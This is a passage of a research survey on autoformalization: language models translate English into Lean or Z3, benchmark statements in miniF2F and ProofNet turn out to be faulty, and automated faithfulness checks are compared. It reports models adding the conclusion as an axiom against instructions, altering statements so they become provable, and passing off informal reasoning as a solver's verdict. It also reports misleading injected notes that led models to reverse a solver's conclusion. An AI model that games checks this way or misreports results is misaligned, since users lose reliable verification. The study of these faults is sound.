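If a model might bend the axioms to suit a proof, an obvious safeguard is to fix the axioms before the proving starts. In Kim and colleagues' two-stage design, the model first writes the axioms and the theorem, with a gap for the proof. In a second stage, the same model receives this file and the original English, with instructions to fill the gap and change nothing else. The results on FOLIO were worse than in one pass:

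| Model and design | Final files that Lean accepted | Uncertain answers | Precision of True and False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one pass | 98.2% | 43.1% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5, two stages | 81.6% | 26.9% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one pass | 94.6% | 42.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, two stages | 85.7% | 36.7% | 78.2% |

GPT-5 ignored the instruction not to add axioms in 107 of its 909 two-stage attempts. Two of these came from problems with faulty premises, and the judge classified the other 105. In 59 of them, GPT-5 added the conclusion as an axiom. In 17, the additions were common knowledge. They had no basis in 13, contradicted the existing axioms in 12, contained mistranslations in two, and were harmless in two.

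GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mainly as a last resort. On most of the affected problems it did so in only some runs, and those runs took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the rest. On FOLIO, it gave 21 wrong definite answers in the baseline and 111 with two stages. For 90 of the 111, the right answer was Uncertain.

The experiment does not show that separating the stages is a bad idea in general. The baseline instructions included a worked example that ends in "Uncertain", while the second-stage instructions showed only a finished proof and asked for another. A model that found its theorem unprovable was not allowed to go back and repair the translation, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction may have caused some of the unfaithfulness. The translation was also locked only by an instruction. A simple comparison of the two files detected all 107 additions,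 so a system could reject such files automatically, much as Lean's comparator rejects a file with an altered theorem.

DeepSeek-R1 made only two changes to the locked axioms, but it still gave 72 wrong definite answers on FOLIO and 39 on Multi-LogiEval. Wrong labels may account for some of these, but the rest must come from mistranslations in the first stage. Comparing the two files cannot reveal a mistranslation, because both contain it.

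The translations also varied from run to run. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all three runs for 94 per cent of FOLIO problems in the baseline, but for only 72 per cent with two stages. Kim and colleagues found that the first stage sometimes used different quantifiers for the same sentence. It translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a statement about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another.

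### The medals in Tokyo

FOLIO's problem 177 has the premise "The United States won the most medals in Tokyo" and labels as True the conclusion that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. Readers easily connect the two because Tokyo hosted those games. But the premise is about a place and the conclusion is about an event, so a formal proof needs a rule connecting them: if a country won the most medals in a place, and an event took place there, then the country won the most medals at that event.

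GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, as a statement about Tokyo. In the second stage it couldn't derive the conclusion, so it added the conclusion itself as an axiom instead of adding the missing rule. Lean accepted the proof. GPT-5 still answered Uncertain, acknowledging that the extra axiom was illegitimate.

DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The proof took one step and nothing changed between the stages. DeepSeek-R1 answered True, and the judge did not detect the mistranslation.

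A benchmark that scores only final answers would mark DeepSeek-R1 right and GPT-5 wrong, although GPT-5 had translated the premise correctly and rejected its own bad proof. The bridging rule is also false if it applies to every event in a city, because Tokyo also hosted the 1964 games, where the Soviet Union won more medals than the United States. Someone has to notice this, because neither Lean nor a comparison of files can detect it.

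Catching DeepSeek-R1's error, like catching the one in the drug rule, requires comparing the formula with the English sentence. Clark and Katz (2026) try to automate that comparison in *FOL-Proof* with a rule-based grammar of English. The proof saves a person no work on a problem this short, and the same is true of the question about Ana.

### Evidence from newer models

Both models are now old. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, and the experiment used a version of GPT-5 from August 2025. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with current models, but two studies from 2026 tested newer models on related tasks.

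*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Each model translated a clause and a claim about it into logic, and Z3 checked whether the claim followed from the clause, contradicted it or did neither ("Neutral"). Z3's answers were right 74.5 per cent of the time with Claude's translations and 45.3 per cent with DeepSeek's, which is below the 48 per cent that always answering "Neutral" would have scored.

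Contracts leave a great deal unstated. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, they moved 71 from "follows" to "Neutral" because the inference needed an assumption that the clause didn't contain. For example, a clause covers information "regardless of the way or form" of disclosure. A lawyer would take that to include conversations, but a solver needs an explicit axiom to reach the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues therefore told the models to write down such assumptions. The models left out some that the proofs needed and invented others, such as permissions and obligations with no basis in the contract. People also find it hard to judge what follows from the text alone, as two annotators agreed on only 81 per cent of the labels.

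Wang and colleagues suggest that when the verdict is "Neutral", the solver could look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change it, and a lawyer could accept or reject them. In the Olympic problem, a person would only have to decide whether "in Tokyo" refers to the last games. This could save checking work, since people would see only the assumptions that affect the answer, but Wang and colleagues have not yet tested it. It also would not catch mistranslations like DeepSeek-R1's, where the proof succeeds without any extra assumption.

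In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) looked for a different kind of gaming. They took 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematics problems, altered each to make it wrong, and had eight models translate both versions into Lean. A faithful translation of a wrong step is a false statement, but models trained specially for formalization often produced a provable statement instead. In one case, a model changed an unknown x from a real number to a natural number in a step that assumed 3ˣ = 5. No natural number satisfies that equation, so the formal statement was vacuous and easy to prove.

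The four general-purpose models, among them Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made such silent corrections less often than the four specialized ones. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training on correct Lean proofs teaches specialized models to favour provable statements. The result fits Kim and colleagues' finding that general-purpose models seldom force a proof in one pass. But the test used mathematical steps for which Lean already has a vocabulary, and nobody pressed the models for a particular answer.

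### Reporting the verdict in words

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, isolated the last step, in which a model reports the solver's verdict to the user. They built logical formulas with eight or ten yes-or-no variables and used Z3 to decide whether any choice of values made each formula true. A separate program confirmed the verdict by testing Z3's solution if Z3 found one, or trying all 256 or 1,024 combinations if it didn't. A language model then received the verified verdict and had to report it and the conclusion that follows from it.

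Under neutral instructions, the five models reversed the conclusion in only 4 of 240 reports, all of them from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

Huang and Deng then inserted misleading text, either inside the formula or in a note beside it, as could happen if part of the material came from an untrusted document. The models reversed the conclusion in 295 of 480 reports, or 61 per cent. The rate ranged from 28 per cent for Qwen 2.5 14B to 91 per cent for gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. In a separate test where the user pressed for a different answer, gpt-oss-20B had never contradicted the verdict. A note that contained no command still led to a reversal 71 per cent of the time, so the models were not simply following instructions.

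In 57 per cent of the reversals, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion from it. A monitor that only checks whether the model misquoted the verdict would miss all of these. Warning the models that the formula and notes were untrusted cut the overall reversal rate to 14 per cent, but a note written to counter the warning raised it to 43 per cent.

Huang and Deng recommend having an ordinary program state the conclusion instead of the model. If "unsatisfiable" always means that a property holds, the program can print "the property holds" and the model can write only the explanation. This works whenever the verdict determines the answer, as it does for True, False and Uncertain. Huang and Deng tested only open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, so their rates may not apply to the strongest current models, but the remedy does not depend on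 which model a system uses.

Models can also misreport a solver's verdict when nobody is trying to mislead them. In one test, Wang and colleagues asked each model to run the solver Z3 on its own formulas and report the result, then ran Z3 themselves. In 15 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the model reported that a claim followed or was contradicted when Z3's result was "Neutral". The top figure, for Qwen 2.5 72B, falls to 29 per cent when formulas that Z3 could not process are excluded. The models had reasoned informally and presented their conclusions as the solver's. *Position* (2026), which argues for tighter links between models and solvers, describes a similar fault called "output override", in which a model disregards a solver's result that conflicts with its own expectation.

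All five models scored higher with these informal answers than Z3 did with their formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was right 83 per cent of the time, against 74.5 per cent for Z3 with Claude's formulas. The models' judgement apparently made up for assumptions missing from the formulas. But a user who believes a solver has checked the answer is relying on the model's judgement instead.

GPT-5 also overrode the verdict on the Olympic question, and it was right to do so. A program that printed the verdict directly would have answered True, based on a proof that assumed its own conclusion. Huang and Deng's remedy guarantees a correct answer only if the formula faithfully translates the English, so a system that adopts it should first reject any proof with added axioms. They advise human reviewers to focus on the translation, since rechecking a certified verdict by hand adds nothing.

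## Errors found in benchmarks of formal mathematics

Even people who know both the mathematics and the formal language often write formal statements that don't match the English. The best evidence comes from benchmarks that measure how well AI systems prove theorems. Each entry pairs a problem in English with a formal statement, usually in Lean, and a system earns a point when the kernel accepts its proof of the formal statement. Most of these formal statements were published without proofs, so a false or trivial one could go unnoticed for years.

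Two of the most widely used benchmarks are miniF2F, with 488 problems mostly from competitions, and ProofNet, with 371 from undergraduate textbooks. People wrote the formal statements in both.

### How often the statements are wrong

Each successive audit of ProofNet has found a higher share of errors. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reported mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries, or 32 per cent. In *ReForm* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues had experts check every entry in ProofNet and miniF2F, and they found errors in 38.5 per cent and 16.4 per cent respectively. *Ground False*, a 2026 audit of 367 ProofNet entries, classes 104 (28 per cent) as mathematically false and another 100 (27 per cent) as unfaithful but not false, which leaves fewer than half that match their English originals.

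The audits disagree partly because people differ on how exact a translation has to be. Expert labels also contain mistakes. *Fyan* (2026), which presents a system for formalizing whole documents, compared two automated judges on 300 of the entries that Chen and colleagues' experts had labelled. In 67 cases, exactly one judge agreed with the label. The simpler judge matched the original label in 45 of these cases and the other judge in 22. After a recheck of the labels, the counts were 24 and 43, so at least 21 of the 67 labels must have changed.

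The 28 per cent figure is probably the most reliable of these, because whether a statement is false is less a matter of opinion, but it does not apply to other benchmarks. The same audit method found unfaithful statements in 4.8 per cent of the entries in the best of six other benchmarks and 60.0 per cent in the worst. *Ground False* attributes this difference mainly to how carefully people had assembled the benchmarks.

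### Three small mistakes

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five Lean benchmarks, including miniF2F and ProofNet. Many of the errors it describes are tiny.

One problem concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on in which, for every positive whole number n, the terms a_d for all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The formal version has "for every natural number n", and Lean's natural numbers start at 0. Lean's list of divisors of 0 is empty, so at n = 0 the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The premise therefore requires 0 = 1, so no sequence can satisfy it and the statement is vacuously true. Restricting n to positive numbers in both the premise and the conclusion fixes the error.

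Another error is omitting conditions from the original problem. In algebra, a Sylow p-subgroup of a finite group is a largest subgroup whose size is a power of p. One textbook exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312 ("normal" is a symmetry condition). The formal version allows p to be any number. A prover can choose p = 1, which gives a one-element subgroup, and this is always normal. The corrected version must require both that p is prime and that it divides 312, because a prime that doesn't divide 312, such as 5, gives the same one-element subgroup.

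Subtraction also causes errors. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 when both are natural numbers. One problem asks on which day t, from 1 to 6, the expression t² − 12t + 180 equals 160. The answer is t = 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. But if t is declared a natural number, Lean computes 4 − 24 as 0, so the expression equals 180 and the formal statement is false. Declaring t an integer fixes the error.

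Sometimes a problem is already wrong in English, before it is translated into Lean. On Lean's online forum, Voss (2025) examined a problem in ProverBench, a benchmark from DeepSeek. The problem is to prove that for every real number α, there are infinitely many pairs of positive whole numbers p and q such that p/q differs from α by less than 1/q². No pair works for α = −2, because p/q is positive and so more than 2 away from α, while 1/q² is at most 1. A faithful translation would therefore be false. The Lean version also let a prover reuse one pair instead of finding infinitely many.

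### What the errors do to a score

| Formal statement | Effect on a prover's score | Danger if someone relies on the result |
|---|---|---|
| False, as with the subtraction | Lowers it, because no proof exists | The system may report a true claim as refuted |
| Too weak, as with the 312 elements | Raises it, because the proof is easier | The proof covers less than the claim |
| Vacuous, as with the divisors of 0 | Raises it, because any conclusion follows | The proof gives the claim no support |

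False statements in a benchmark limit the score a prover can reach. If 28 per cent of ProofNet is false, even a perfect prover can't score more than about 72 per cent. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements with machine-proved defects and repaired them by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals, all of which were unprovable. After the repair, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

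Weak formal statements, by contrast, inflate provers' scores. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found discrepancies between the English and the Lean in more than half of miniF2F's problems and corrected over 300 formal statements. They judged 45 problems in the test half to be excessively simplified. Goedel-Prover-SFT had solved 33 of these, but solved only 13 once the statements matched the English. The stronger Goedel-V2 solved 42 before the corrections and 36 after.

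A benchmark can contain both errors that make problems unprovable and errors that make them too easy, and their effects on a model's score partly cancel out. Sixteen miniF2F problems had been unprovable, and Goedel-V2 solved nine of them after they were corrected. Its overall score on the test half still fell from 82.0 to 74.2 per cent, because more of the corrections made problems harder than made them easier.

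Errors also distort the scores of translators. Some benchmarks count a translation as right if it is logically equivalent to an expert's reference statement. When the reference is wrong, a faithful translation counts as wrong and one with the same mistake counts as right. In a forum exchange (Poiroux and Meiburg, 2024), Poiroux warned that such scores could favour models whose mistakes resemble those of humans.

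Programs can find some of these defects. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran a set of checkers over 13 versions of the five benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings. Many of these are harmless, and the same problem often appears in several versions, so the total isn't an error count. The checkers certified a defect in 398 cases, 199 of which were facts that ProverBench had declared as axioms. Subtler mismatches of meaning need other tests, which a later section covers.

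Rechecking a proof does not show whether the formal statement matches the English problem. In a 2026 audit, *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu rechecked 635 published miniF2F proofs by two AI provers with the kernel, and all of them passed. Eleven also relied on compiled code, the shortcut behind the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Yet an automated comparison of the Lean with the English flagged 15.2 per cent of the statements in one set. That is close to the 16.4 per cent that Chen and colleagues' experts found in miniF2F, but the two methods may have flagged different statements.

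Yang and colleagues also looked at a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2. Its published miniF2F "proofs" were the benchmark's own statements with gaps in place of the proofs, so readers could not use them to verify its reported score.

A benchmark score can also include proofs that the kernel never checked. A bug in Lean, since fixed, could silently drop a theorem before it reached the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identified at least three such "proofs" among those claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

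### From the English problem to a proof

Ospanov and colleagues held AI systems to the standard of a mathematics olympiad, where contestants read each problem in ordinary language and get no credit for solving an easier one. A translator had up to 128 attempts to translate each miniF2F problem into a formal statement, and a prover had 32 attempts to prove that statement. People then compared the proved theorem with the original problem.

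Earlier papers had reported success rates of about 97 per cent for translation and 69 per cent for proving. If the two steps succeeded independently at those rates, about 67 per cent of problems would pass both. Ospanov and colleagues reported an actual rate of about 36 per cent, though one pairing in their detailed results, with the newer Goedel-V2, reached 49.2 per cent on the test half.

Much of the shortfall arises because the 97 per cent was based on language models' judgement. One model translated each Lean statement back into English, and a second compared the result with the original problem. When Lean experts read the same translator's Lean statements, they accepted about 66 per cent. The prover's 69 per cent was also too high, because many of the benchmark's formal statements were easier than the original problems. Faithful translations of those problems gave the prover harder theorems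 than the ones it had solved in the published tests.

With the same models, the best pairing's score rose from 49.2 per cent to 69.7 per cent on the corrected benchmark, or to 61.5 per cent on an edition that restores the wording of the original competitions. These were small systems from 2025, and current ones are far stronger, but a better prover still can't prove a false statement or notice that a weak statement has left something out.

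### Translations that compile

A formal statement compiles if Lean finds no errors in its grammar or types. Developers often use this as a first test of a translation because it is automatic and takes little compute. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how much this test misses. They had several AI systems translate 227 statements into Lean from four open textbooks, three for undergraduates and one for a first graduate course.

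Their main system was an agent built on GPT-5.2. It could request a draft from a specialized translator, search for definitions and submit its work to Lean for error messages. Of its 227 translations, 198 compiled (87.2 per cent) and 131 also passed a test of faithfulness (57.7 per cent). That means 66 per cent of the compiling translations passed. (The first version of the paper, from June 2026, gave 89.5 and 60.5 per cent, or about 68 per cent of those that compiled.)

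To pass, a translation needed at least nine points out of ten from both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhang and colleagues calibrated this test against human judgments. An expert read a random sample of 70 translations that had passed and judged 67 of them faithful. Three reviewers who did not know the test's verdicts read all 67 translations that had compiled but failed the test, and a majority judged 13 of them faithful. Correcting for both kinds of error gives about 138 faithful translations out of 198, or 70 per cent. The test's verdict matched that of the majority of reviewers on 54 of 59 outputs from a different system, Harmonic's Aristotle.

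The reviewers often disagreed. One textbook statement is that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation left out the condition that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the formal conditions but does not contain the identity. The three reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 points.

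Lean's error messages help the agent but also lead to most of its unfaithful translations. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 translations that compiled, and 45 of them passed the test. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and 127 passed, so the number that compiled but failed rose from 9 to 76. The messages concern only grammar and types, so a model can remove an error by changing the claim. A long series of repairs is a bad sign. When error messages were available, 83 per cent of runs with one or two steps gave a translation that passed, compared with 12 per cent of runs with 19 to 24 steps, although harder statements probably also take more steps.

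Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra produced translations that compiled for 94 per cent of the statements, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 96 per cent. GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted each model's translations of 83 per cent of the statements. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejections more closely and found only four real translation errors. The true number could be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and Opus was partly reviewing its own work. GPT-6 Astra and Opus may also have seen the textbooks in training.

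Even so, the result points to a practical problem for reviewers. Suppose a judge rejects 10 per cent of faithful translations and accepts 10 per cent of unfaithful ones. If 30 translations in 100 are unfaithful, the judge rejects 27 of them and 7 faithful ones, so 79 per cent of its rejections are real errors. If only 1 in 100 is unfaithful, the share drops to 8 per cent. Reviewers who check the rejections will then spend most of their time on faithful translations, while a few unfaithful ones still get through.

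### Training data and certificates

Misstatements do little harm when a prover uses them for practice, as in the 2022 experiment by Wu and colleagues. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

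To give AlphaProof enough practice problems, its developers used a language model to turn about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and learned from the attempts that Lean confirmed. If a mistranslation made a true statement false, AlphaProof could still learn by disproving it. Hubert and colleagues write that each statement was useful "regardless of its fidelity" to the original problem. A prover learns little from a vacuous statement, but the only loss is some computer time.

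Hubert and colleagues tested their system on statements that people had formalized by hand, including a corrected version of miniF2F. Faithfulness matters in testing because a score is supposed to show how well the system solves the original problems. It also matters when training a model to translate English into formal statements. Chen and colleagues therefore rewarded their model's final statement only if it compiled and an automated judge found it consistent with the English. They rewarded the model separately for accurately criticizing its own drafts.

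An error in a formal statement does the most damage when someone uses its proof as a certificate for one particular claim. A benchmark with a few bad entries can still rank provers roughly in the right order, but a certificate depends entirely on its one statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an error in the formal version of Problem 124, from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The version that the prover Aristotle proved was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the mistake until the proof turned out to be trivial. People recheck the statement when a famous open problem turns out to have an easy proof, but they expect routine claims about programs or contracts to have easy proofs, so an easy proof there would not alert them to a mistake.

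## Automated tests of whether a formal statement keeps its meaning

An expert can compare a few hundred benchmark problems with their Lean versions by reading, but some sources are much larger. The Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), an online reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has 8,833 numbered equations. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes how AI agents are translating it into Lean. By October 2026 the agents had stated 1,326 of the equations and proved 1,142, but only 641 counted as verified, which requires passing a set of automated checks of the statement's meaning. In rare cases an expert can overrule the checks, such as when the DLMF has a misprint.

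### One formula through four checks

The gamma function, written Γ, extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. One DLMF equation is Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π/sin(πs), for every complex number s that is not an integer.

In the first check, the language model GPT-5.5 compares the DLMF equation with the Lean statement and reports whether they match, which costs about 4 cents per statement. Because the model can see the original equation, it may detect a discrepancy but still report a match.

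In the second check, back-translation, Gemini 3.1 Pro translates the Lean statement into English without seeing the original. Comments are removed from the Lean first because they can repeat the source equation. GPT-5.5 then compares the translation with the DLMF. For a correct Lean version of the gamma formula, the translation begins "For any complex number z that is not an integer".

If the Lean version left out the condition that s is not an integer, it would cover cases that the DLMF excludes but still have a valid proof. Division by zero gives 0 in Lean, and Mathlib assigns Γ the value 0 at 0, −1, −2 and so on, where the gamma function is undefined, so both sides of the formula are 0 at every integer. Back-translation can catch the missing condition, because the English would begin "For any complex number z".

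In the third check, a program converts both sides of the formula into calculations, evaluates them at points from the stated domain and compares the results. This would almost certainly miss the omitted condition, because randomly chosen points hardly ever land on an integer. It is much better at finding wrong formulas. If the Lean statement had π · sin(πs) in place of π/sin(πs), the two sides would agree at s = 1/2, where both equal π. But at s = 1/4 the left side is about 4.44 and the right side about 2.22, which is enough to refute the statement. The check misses a domain that is too narrow, since a version restricted to real numbers between 0 and 1 would pass at every point. It also doesn't work for definitions, limits or infinite sums.

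The fourth check looks for vacuous statements among those already proved. A program replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the conditions contradict each other. Suppose the Lean statement required both that s is not an integer and that sin(πs) = 0, which no number satisfies. A proof that used the contradiction would also prove the placeholder, and the check would flag the statement. But a proof that ignored the extra condition and used Mathlib's general theorem about Γ would not prove the placeholder, so the check would miss that the statement is vacuous.

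The program also tests whether Lean's simplest proof methods settle the statement, which can expose a definition with no content. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) gives an example in which a model defined "congruent number", a term from number theory, as simply True, and the file compiled.

### Errors that only one check found

Mei and Douglas added the fourth check because of an error about the Fresnel integral C(z), a function used in optics. The DLMF orders the zeros x + iy of C, with x and y positive, by increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed a list of all these zeros in order of increasing real part, but no such list exists. By symmetry, every zero x + iy has a partner at y + ix. Far from the origin there are zeros with y arbitrarily close to 0, so their partners have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, and there is no smallest real part to start the list.

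The statement was vacuous, but it passed the back-translation check and all the model judges. Replacing "real part" with "absolute value" in the Lean code wouldn't have been enough to fix it, because a zero and its partner have the same absolute value, so a strictly increasing list can't contain both.

Substituting numbers was enough to expose an error in one of the textbook statements that Zhang and colleagues had collected. The statement bounds an expression built from the Taylor series of a function. For the function eᶻ and the first two terms of its series, it requires a constant C such that |z| ≤ C|z|² for every z up to size 1. At z = 0.001, C must be at least 1,000, and it must grow as z gets closer to 0, so no constant works. The Lean translation faithfully reproduced the textbook's false claim, which is why every model judge accepted it.

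In that collection, the numerical check flagged 41 statements whose translations GPT-5.2 had accepted. Expert review found a real defect in all 41, usually in the textbook. The DLMF project has also found three misprinted equations in the DLMF, which its editors have confirmed. One equation names the wrong function, and at a test point its two sides equal 1.5982 and 0.3972.

### Which errors the checks catch

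To compare the checks, Mei and Douglas planted 160 errors in Lean versions of DLMF equations. They also included 17 real errors from the project's history. The table gives a selection:

| Type of error | Cases | GPT-5.5 sees both texts | Back-translation | Numbers | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible conditions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong function or object | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
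| Points where a function has no value | 20 | 18 | 18 | 13 | 1 |
| Quantifiers and limits | 16 | 14 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Part of the original left out | 12 | 12 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Real errors from the project | 17 | 15 | 13 | 6 | 1 |

The vacuity check found none of the impossible conditions, probably because it needs a finished proof and the altered statements had no proofs. The models caught all of them, so planted contradictions were evidently easier to spot than the contradiction about Fresnel zeros. Numbers helped most where part of the original was missing. Back-translation caught 7 of those 12 errors, and the combined method caught 11.

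On the full test set of 471 statements, the combined method accepted 105, of which 5 were wrong (4.8 per cent). GPT-5.5 alone accepted 178, of which 28 were wrong (15.7 per cent). However, the combined method wrongly flagged 45 per cent of the correct statements, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-5.5.

### Proving that two formalizations are equivalent

If a trusted formalization of a claim already exists, a prover can compare a new one with it by showing that each implies the other. Taken literally, this test is far too loose. Any two theorems imply each other, because one can prove either without using the other, so Fermat's Last Theorem would count as equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. Lean's built-in test for whether two expressions are the same by calculation is too strict. *SemantEq* (2026) points out that it treats 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 as the same statement, but x + y = z and y + x = z as different.

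Practical methods fall between these extremes. One method, BEq, assumes the first statement and tries to prove the second using only a limited set of proof steps. The proof must use the assumption. BEq then repeats the test in the other direction. *SemantEq* enforces the restriction more strictly by examining the finished proof object. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) instead matches the two statements part by part.

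A proof that two formal statements are equivalent is strong evidence that they have the same meaning, but failure to find a proof is only weak evidence that they differ. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* reports that an improved version of BEq recognized 48.3 per cent of the correct formalizations in one labelled set, up from 30.9 per cent for a simpler version. When Zhang and colleagues applied BEq to 183 pairs of translations that their model judges had accepted, it proved 113 pairs equivalent and was inconclusive on the other 70.

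### Deriving the readings of a sentence by fixed rules

FOL-Proof, the system by Clark and Katz, produces reference formulas without using a language model to interpret the sentence. It analyses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules that linguists wrote by hand. A second program works out the possible scopes of words such as "every" and "some", and fixed rules turn each result into a logical formula. Z3 then tests whether the language model's translation is equivalent to any of these formulas.

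"Every student read a book", for example, can mean that each student read some book or that they all read the same one. FOL-Proof accepts a translation that matches either reading. It rejects a translation only if it finishes its search without finding a match, and it abstains if the sentence is too complex or the search runs out of time.

Clark and Katz tested FOL-Proof on 2,000 long sentences, half paired with a correct formula and half with a formula containing one deliberate error. It classified all 2,000 correctly. The best of three language models accepted 98.8 per cent of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9 per cent of the wrong ones. Those models were small, with 4 to 7 billion parameters, so current models would probably do much better.

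The grammar permits some readings that people rarely intend. In five cases, FOL-Proof interpreted "some A does not P" as "no A does P", and accepted translations with that meaning. It also abstained on about 22 per cent of the correct translations in ProofWriter, a benchmark of simple rules and facts in English. When Clark and Katz required it to approve every sentence in a problem before a logic engine could answer, all the answers were right, but the system answered only 25.5 per cent of the ProofWriter questions.

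### A trained score and a set of probes

Singh and colleagues built GenV, a verifier that needs reference formulas only during training. They used Z3 to label 2,591 machine translations as equivalent or not equivalent to a reference, and added 732 near misses, such as a formula with ">" changed to "<". They then trained a language model to answer "Yes" or "No" when shown a problem and a translation, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

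Given one equivalent and one non-equivalent translation, GenV scored the equivalent one higher about 96 per cent of the time. Back-translation was right 58 per cent of the time in a related test, barely better than guessing. GenV's figure fell to 64 per cent on LogicNLI, a benchmark with an unfamiliar style of logic. The results also depend on what the translations are compared with. On a set of disputed translations, GenV was better than an ordinary model judge at predicting equivalence to the reference (91 against 65 per cent), but worse at predicting what a panel of language models thought the English meant (68 against 78 per cent).

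Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, propose a test called bidirectional provability fingerprinting. A model reads the English claim and writes "probes", including statements that should follow from the claim and statements that should imply it. Another model translates the probes into Lean, which is then run for up to 30 seconds on each to check whether the expected relation can be proved. A formal statement that is too strong still implies everything it should, so probes that should imply it are needed to catch the error. Probes that should follow from it catch statements that are too weak. They report that the method detects 89.6 per cent of unfaithful statements at a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, compared with 63.3 per cent for a model judge at the same rate.

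The theory behind the method has the same gap as the loose equivalence test. One of its examples is the theorem that every continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains a maximum, so some x satisfies f(x) ≥ f(y) for all y. Swapping the quantifiers gives "for every y there is an x with f(x) ≥ f(y)", which is trivial, since x can equal y. Mohammad and Sheikh call this unfaithful, but both versions are theorems, so each implies the other and the swapped one counts as faithful under their definition. If the method does tell such pairs apart, it must be because Lean's search stops after 30 seconds, since the two versions have the same provable consequences.

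### Whether trust returns to a model

A common objection to all these checks is that they may only shift trust from the model that translates to the model that judges the translation. Something has to compare the formal statement with the English, and if a person doesn't, a model probably does.

This is largely true of acceptances. The direct judge, back-translation, GenV and the probes all rely on a model's understanding of English. An equivalence proof needs a trusted reference, which rarely exists for a new claim. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) applies a variant of back-translation to written policies. This variant translates the English back into logic and compares the two formulas with a solver. The comparison is exact, but the translations still come from models. As Clark and Katz point out, the backward translation can preserve a systematic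 error from the forward one.

Even the numerical check depends on a correct link between each function in Lean and the program that computes it. On one collection of research-level statements, wrong links caused 4 of the check's 12 alarms. The cost records also list 3,961 paid calls to an outside service for 1,539 statements, so models apparently help set up the calculations. FOL-Proof is least open to the objection, because people can inspect its rules once and reuse them for thousands of sentences. But a language model helped write the rules that adapt it to each benchmark, so people do need to inspect them.

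A rejection, by contrast, requires no trust in whoever proposed the counterexample, because anyone can check it. For the gamma formula, that means recomputing the two sides at s = 1/4. A counterexample is also useful for one of Mohammad and Sheikh's own examples. The original claim is that a structure-preserving map between groups is one-to-one if only the identity maps to the identity. The Lean version replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses. This makes the claim false, although Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a difference of convention that no probe could reveal. One counterexample maps the whole numbers from 0 upwards, under addition, to {0, 1}, where the operation is to take the larger value. It sends 0 to 0 and every other number to 1. The map preserves the structure and only 0 goes to 0, but 1 and 2 both go to 1.

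A counterexample shows that a formal statement is false, but not whether the error is in the translation or the source. Counterexamples also can't reveal a formal statement that is true but weaker than the source. Detecting such a statement requires a person or a program to compare its meaning with that of the source.

*Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) extends automated testing to new definitions, for which other checks may have no reference to compare against. Its system, Theo, lists well-known facts about each new concept and tries to prove them from the concept's Lean definition, much as programmers run small tests on each part of a program. A failed proof suggests that the definition is wrong, or at least awkward to use. A person can read the list of facts and judge whether it tests the right things.

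### How independent the judges are

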